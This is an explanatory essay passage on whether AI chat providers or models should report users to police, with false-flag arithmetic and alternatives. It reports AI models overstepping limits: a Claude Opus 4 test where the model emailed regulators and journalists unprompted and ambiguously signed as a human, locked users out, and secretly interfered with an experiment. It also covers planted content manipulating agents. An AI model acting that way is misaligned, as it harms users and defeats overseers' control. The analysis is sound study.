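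They borrow the idea from a federal law on drug and alcohol addiction treatment. Prosecutors generally can't use a patient's treatment records against the patient without consent or a court order, so people can admit to illegal drug use to get help. For AI conversations, the researchers would require a judge's approval before prosecutors used a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself. The judge could ask whether the report met the first four conditions, and whether the user had done anything beyond typing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way.

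Zhou's case would pass easily because he had sent messages to his former girlfriend. The Florida woman's case would depend largely on the gun. If she had bought one that day for an attack, a judge could treat the purchase as preparation. If she had invented it, the prosecution would rest on her words alone, and the judge might refuse.

In *United States v. Chase*, the Ninth Circuit similarly distinguished a psychiatrist's warning from her testimony. The case for protecting conversations with a general-purpose chatbot is weaker, since most people don't use it for treatment. But the proposal would only add a hearing, which is less protection than a privilege provides.

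Police might object that an arrest is sometimes the best way to stop an attack. They could still arrest someone if they found evidence of a crime beyond the chat. Florida also lets them ask a judge for a risk protection order, which temporarily takes guns away from a dangerous person without a conviction. Deputies could use such an order to deal with a new gun even if the diary entry wasn't a crime. The separation would have a real drawback when police found no weapon or preparation but still believed the person was going to act.

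Limits on punishment would also leave people exposed to the investigation itself, so they can't make up for a bad decision to report. A woman taken from her home by armed deputies has already suffered a serious harm, even if a judge later throws out the charge.

### How many reports would be wrong?

Even accurate screening would produce many bad reports, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has one billion users and 100 of them are planning one. Its software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags just 0.01% of everyone else:

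planners flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless users flagged = 999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000

The software wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000, but harmless users outnumber planners by about ten million to one. That makes about 1,000 false flags for every planner, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is right.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they keep 80% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones:

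planners reported = 90 × 0.80 = 72

harmless users reported = 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

The police receive about 1,072 reports, and roughly one in 15 concerns someone planning an attack. The review removes 99,000 false alarms, but it also dismisses 18 people planning attacks. The software had already missed another ten, so 28 go unreported.

The company can change these numbers by telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented rates for different thresholds.

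| Reviewers' threshold | True flags kept | False flags kept | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless users reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 45 | 55 | 100 | 31% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 81 | 19 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Lowering the threshold catches more planners, but also more harmless people for each additional planner. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 27 planners and 900 harmless people, or about 33 harmless people per planner. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds only nine planners and 4,000 harmless people, or about 444 per planner. OpenAI loosened its criteria after Tumbler Ridge, though nobody outside the company knows its real rates.

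The company could also set the software to flag more people. If it then caught 99% of planners but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, reviewers would face about a million false flags instead of 100,000. At the middle threshold, they would report 79 planners, seven more than before, and 10,000 harmless people.

The arithmetic depends on how many people are planning attacks and how much they reveal. If most attackers never mentioned their plans to a chatbot, no threshold would catch them. Reviewers would also find some false flags harder to dismiss than others. A crime novel is fairly easy to recognise, but a drunken threat that names a real person can look exactly like a plan.

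Companies could check how accurate their reports are by asking police what happened after each one, but they should not count arrests as successes. Many of the 1,000 harmless users may have typed explicit threats that they never meant to carry out. If Florida's statute covers messages to a chatbot, prosecutors could charge those users too, and a false alarm would be counted as a conviction. A better measure would be whether police found a weapon, a victim or preparations that they hadn't learned about from the chat.

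Mistaken reports may also affect users whom nobody reports. Cheon and colleagues cite a study that found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance. This evidence is indirect, because reading an encyclopedia differs from confiding in a chatbot. Still, if users learn from the Florida case never to mention violent thoughts, chatbots will have fewer chances to direct them to help.

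### Alternatives to calling the police

When a user sends a worrying message, a company can set a much lower threshold for showing them a helpline number than for reporting them to the police. Showing the number to 100,000 people by mistake would annoy some of them, but sending deputies to 100,000 homes by mistake would be a disaster.

The mildest step is a warning inside the conversation. After the Florida woman's first message, Claude could have told her that staff might read it and could contact the police, then asked whether she meant what she wrote. She would have had about 20 hours to calm down or explain herself before she wrote about the gun. A warning would also have clarified the legal position, since someone who repeats a threat after reading it can't easily say she thought the conversation was a private diary. The drawback is that a real attacker might stop typing and keep planning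 elsewhere.

Crisis services can do more than a warning because a trained person can listen and ask questions. They suit suicidal users especially well. Cheon and colleagues would keep the police out of these cases unless the user also threatened someone else, and they cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared forced intervention. A user who planned to kill his family and then himself would need both a crisis service and a report to the police, and the company should send the police only the part about his family. But a helpline can't take away a gun or protect Anna, and it works only if the user calls.

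OpenAI can also notify someone the user has chosen, through its Trusted Contact feature. If a user seems at serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells them that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. Any notice to the contact leaves out the details of the chat. Meta similarly alerts parents of teenagers who talk about hurting themselves. A person checks each flagged chat before Meta sends an alert, but Meta tells the parent even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous.

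Both companies explain these alerts more precisely than they explain their reports to the police, which suggests that they could explain those reports just as clearly. But the alerts are designed for self-harm, and extending them to threats against others would be riskier. An angry man's brother, once alerted, might persuade him to hand over his gun or might help him use it. Anna's husband could also have named Anna as his contact years earlier, when they were happily married. She would then learn from a notice without details that he needed support, and she might go to see him.

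For the husband's threat against Anna, the researchers' approach would probably start with a question and a referral to counselling, because he has named a target but hasn't mentioned a weapon, a time or any preparation. If he answered that he had bought a gun and was driving to her new address, the company should call the police at once. If his agent's persistent memory already contained a gun purchase from six months earlier, a reviewer would have to decide whether the purchase was part of a plan or had nothing to do with Anna. Sending the police his entire memory file would expose years of his private life without answering that question.

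## Claude Opus 4 and later models: should the model itself report?

In the Florida case, people at Anthropic allegedly read the woman's messages before anyone called the police. But if Anna's husband typed his threat to an agent that can send email, the agent could write to Anna or the police within seconds, before anyone at the company knew.

People who argue about whether an AI should "report" a user often fail to distinguish four acts. The agent could tell the husband that it is treating his words as a possible threat, and ask whether he means them. It could refuse to continue a task, such as finding out when Anna leaves work. It could flag the conversation to the provider or, on a work account, to someone his employer has chosen. Or it could contact an outsider, such as Anna, the police or a journalist, without being asked.

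Asking the user questions or refusing to help reveals nothing to anyone new. A flag lets a few more people read the conversation, but they can dismiss the flag, whereas nobody can take back an email to the police. A mediator who heard the threat would probably question the husband, and perhaps end the session, before calling anyone. The dispute about AI is mostly over whether a model should ever contact an outsider on its own.

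### The drug-trial test

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's published report on its tests of the model. Testers gave the model an email tool and the role of information-management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. They instructed it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. A simulated user then asked it a simple, loosely related question.

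While answering, the model found documents that pointed to fraud. Executives apparently planned to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 87 serious adverse events in a drug trial when there had been 142. They also planned to record three deaths as unrelated to the drug and to destroy the original data. The model emailed a summary to the FDA and a federal inspector general, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. It did all this in a single turn, so the user had no chance to stop it.

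The model signed the email as both "AI Assistant" and "Clinical Data Analyst", so an official might have thought a person had sent it. It also offered to testify, but no court has a settled way of taking testimony from software.

In other tests with similar instructions, Opus 4 locked users out of systems and sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic considered this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. The company advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

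The drug-trial test illustrates that danger, because the testers had invented the company and all the evidence in its files. A competitor or a sacked employee who planted similar documents in a real company's system could have triggered the same email.

Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 simulated conversations to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 (14%) for Opus 4, 42 and 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4. The tendency therefore doesn't simply grow as models improve. These figures don't show how often a model would report an ordinary user, because they include drastic actions of every kind and Anthropic had written many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

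A model might also behave differently if it detects a test. Opus 4 made remarks suggesting that it had detected a test in five of the 414 conversations, and Sonnet 4 did so in 18, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What makes a model more likely to report

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) studied the behaviour more systematically by placing models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct. A model counted as whistleblowing if it disclosed suspected misconduct to someone outside the conversation without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions nudged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, more tools or a detailed workflow.

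These results make it hard to treat a model's report as a considered judgment about danger. Two men could type the same threat to the same model, and police might visit only one of them because a developer had added a sentence about integrity to instructions that neither man could see. A mediator's decision can also depend on mood or workload, but the parties know who is listening. The effect of extra tools and workflows is more encouraging, because it suggests that developers could reduce unrequested emails to the police by giving the model another way to raise a concern, such as a tool that sends it to a named person.

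Other tests cast doubt on whether models can tell which conduct deserves a report. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI to audit other models, and found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets. Models can also go beyond reporting. In tests Anthropic described in 2026, several models objected to an AI experiment and interfered with it without permission, in at least one case secretly.

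### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes an exception where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm rule would encourage people to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to reporting a user to the police.

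The constitution accordingly tells Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as ruled out for now. Askell and Carlsmith accept that it could be right in principle, in cases of severe misconduct and after Claude has tried everything else. But they don't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and they point out that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still raise a concern in the conversation, decline to help, or use a reporting channel opened by someone with the authority to do so. The constitution also ranks human oversight of AI above ethics where the two conflict, even when Claude is confident it is right.

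The ban would probably stop Claude from emailing Anna about her husband's threat, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from acting. A user who read only the constitution might reasonably conclude that Claude would not report him, yet deputies could still come to his door because separate software had flagged the chat for the company's staff.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) included whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt on its own. It also called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. If two of its highest-ranking rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing. When a model must choose between a user's privacy and another person's safety, doing nothing means keeping the secret.

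OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new rules mostly discourage models from reporting, though the call for good judgment could sound like an invitation to do so.

One of them requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that would burden the user far more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions. A police visit is a heavy burden that the husband didn't ask for. An instruction to "act boldly", like the one in the drug-trial test, probably wouldn't count as permission either, because it doesn't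 mention contacting regulators. In August nobody could override this rule, but users can now relax it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that change and noted a new rule against using another agent to get around a prohibition.

On oversight, the new Spec describes the model's judgment as fallible even when the model is confident. It says concerns about dangerous AI behaviour, or about decisions by the people in charge, should go through legitimate channels where they exist. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, that rule is about controlling AI systems and doesn't obviously cover a husband who threatens his wife.

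The clearest new guidance is on privacy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec now expressly requires contextual integrity, the standard researchers already use to test assistants' memories. In the Spec's example, a woman has told the model in private that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts an email to her colleagues. The same rule would have kept Paul's medication out of the email to Ellie's school. KIberblick also says that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a user can't treat the rule as a guarantee.

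The pregnancy example is easy because nobody gains from the disclosure. Mowshowitz criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model without guidance for hard cases. A threat to kill someone is one of the hardest, because respecting the setting would protect the husband but telling Anna might save her life. Neither company has published a worked example in which its model has to make that choice.

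### The only witness

The case for letting a model report is strongest when nobody else could. Some models run on the user's own computer, with no company receiving the messages. Others run in sealed hardware, or in business deployments where the customer holds the encryption keys. If the husband described his plan to a model on his laptop, no human reviewer would see it, so only the model could warn anyone.

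*AIs as Whistleblowers* applies a similar argument to misconduct inside AI companies. AI agents there can read file systems and staff messages, and monitoring software can read the logs of employees and other AI systems. Either may find evidence that no honest employee has seen. *AIs as Whistleblowers* concedes that it is unclear whether today's systems can report well, but argues that nobody has seriously tried to train them to. Developers have treated such reports as a fault to remove instead of teaching models to match the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence.

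A model that reports sugar in sweets is badly trained, and better training might fix it. But good calibration needs feedback, so a developer would have to find out which reports of real threats were right. Police rarely tell companies this, and the developer would never learn about most of the people whom the model failed to report.

There is also some evidence that AI agents make misconduct more common. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people asked AI agents for profitable misconduct more often than they asked human agents, and the AI agents complied more often. In their own experiment, 600 people and three language models gave or followed instructions about reporting the results of die rolls, where a false report could earn money at a charity's expense. The researchers concluded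 that an outside observer could limit the damage. This supports having someone who can report, but the whistleblower in their design is a third party, not the agent that received the instructions.

An employee who refuses to falsify a form also prevents harm without telling anyone, and so can a model. But refusal protects people only when the harm depends on the model's help. In the drug-trial case, refusing would not have been enough, because the executives could carry out their plan without the model. The husband doesn't need its help either.

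### False evidence, repeated mistakes and nobody to question

A model that receives a worrying message can ask the user about it, but it usually can't check the answer. It can't visit a home, call a neighbour or see the user's face. A mediator can't visit the home either, but has usually met both parties and can call a colleague before deciding.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent that reads email. Suppose the husband's agent would contact the police if it found evidence of a planned attack. Anyone who wanted him arrested could send him a message that appeared to confirm a plan to buy a gun and meet outside Anna's house. The agent would read it even if the husband never opened it. In a custody fight, such a false report could help the other side a good deal. This risk is realistic because Jarin and colleagues have already shown that hostile content can make an agent email private facts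 to strangers. A firm rule against unrequested reports removes the incentive to plant false evidence for the agent to report.

Every copy of a model shares the same training, so a mistake that one person might make occasionally can recur across all of the model's conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people in one month type "I could kill her for this" without meaning it. If each had spoken to a different human listener, and one listener in a hundred took the words literally and reported them, there would be 200 false reports. If they all typed to one model that had learned to take the phrase literally, there could be close to 20,000. The developer can correct the error in every copy at once, which no professional body can do with its members, but by then the police will have visited many people.

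A false report also raises the question of who is responsible. The parties can sue a mediator who breaks a promise of secrecy, complain to the programme that appointed him and sometimes, as in *Rinaker*, have a judge question him. A model can't be sued or lose a licence, so the husband would have to sue the provider or the company that built the agent, and each could blame the other's instructions. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the provider might also have to explain why its software sent his words to Anna instead of the police.

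Asking the model why it reported the husband wouldn't settle much. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic tested whether models admit to using a clue that changed their answer to a question, and found them far from perfectly faithful. A model's explanation may be a plausible story written afterwards. Unlike with a mediator, investigators can run the same model on the same conversation many times, changing one detail at a time. If it reported the husband whenever the word "gun" appeared, even in a remark about a film, they would find out. To allow this, the company would need to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its memory as they stood on the day.

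These objections are much weaker against a flag that goes to a trained person. A reviewer can dismiss a forged email or a figure of speech before it harms anyone, and can be questioned later about the decision. The reviewer may also be wrong, but the mistake would not automatically repeat in thousands of other conversations.

### What persistent memory adds

Memory helps most with threats that look ambiguous on their own. Suppose Paul asks his assistant for Ruth's new address. The request is routine if he has collected Ellie every Thursday for a year, but alarming if he has spent a month asking when Ruth is alone and whether her building has cameras. A model that sees only the latest message can't tell which case it is, and neither can a human reviewer who sees only one flagged message.

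But the assistant's memory might also contain the entry "Paul has threatened to kill Ruth", from the angry remark he made in his caucus more than eight months earlier. Combined with the request for her address, that entry could make an ordinary father look like a stalker. A forged email could do similar damage if the agent saved its contents as a fact about the user. The false fact would no longer be linked to the email and would seem to support any later suspicion.

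According to KIberblick, the revised Spec's rules on memory include weighing a stored item's usefulness against the risks that it is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it or that it is about to reach the wrong audience. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and should ask or disclose its assumption when a matter is sensitive or an action costly. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a supplier's bank details change.

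If the assistant followed those rules, it would ask Paul why he needed the address and mention that it was relying on an old note. He might explain that handovers of Ellie had moved to Ruth's new flat. A dangerous man could give the same explanation, so asking wouldn't remove the risk to Ruth, but it would give a reviewer better information than the note alone. The assistant could also decline to look up the address and suggest that Paul ask Ruth, which would be only a minor inconvenience for an innocent father.

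Any flag it then sent to a reviewer should quote the user's exact words with dates and label the assistant's inferences as inferences. It should leave out Paul's medication, his finances and the rest of his caucus unless they bear on the danger. A fixed form with fields for quotes, dates and inferences would be easier to audit than a free-text summary, which might be as persuasive as the email to the FDA.

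Always-on agents make the choice more pressing because they can act while the user is asleep. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that have their own computers and work across the user's connected apps. Users set rules for what these agents may do alone, and a separate check runs before they act. Such a check could hold an unrequested email to the police and refer the matter to a person.

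Users could also authorise a report in advance. Anna might tell her own agent to forward any threat from her husband to the police. The agent would then be following her instruction, using evidence he had sent her, which seems no more troubling than asking a friend to do it. Similarly, a developer whose model runs without human review could offer an emergency-call function for explicit, immediate threats to life, provided it told users about the function before they started typing. The husband could turn it off or choose another model, so it would protect Anna only if he hadn't thought to do so.
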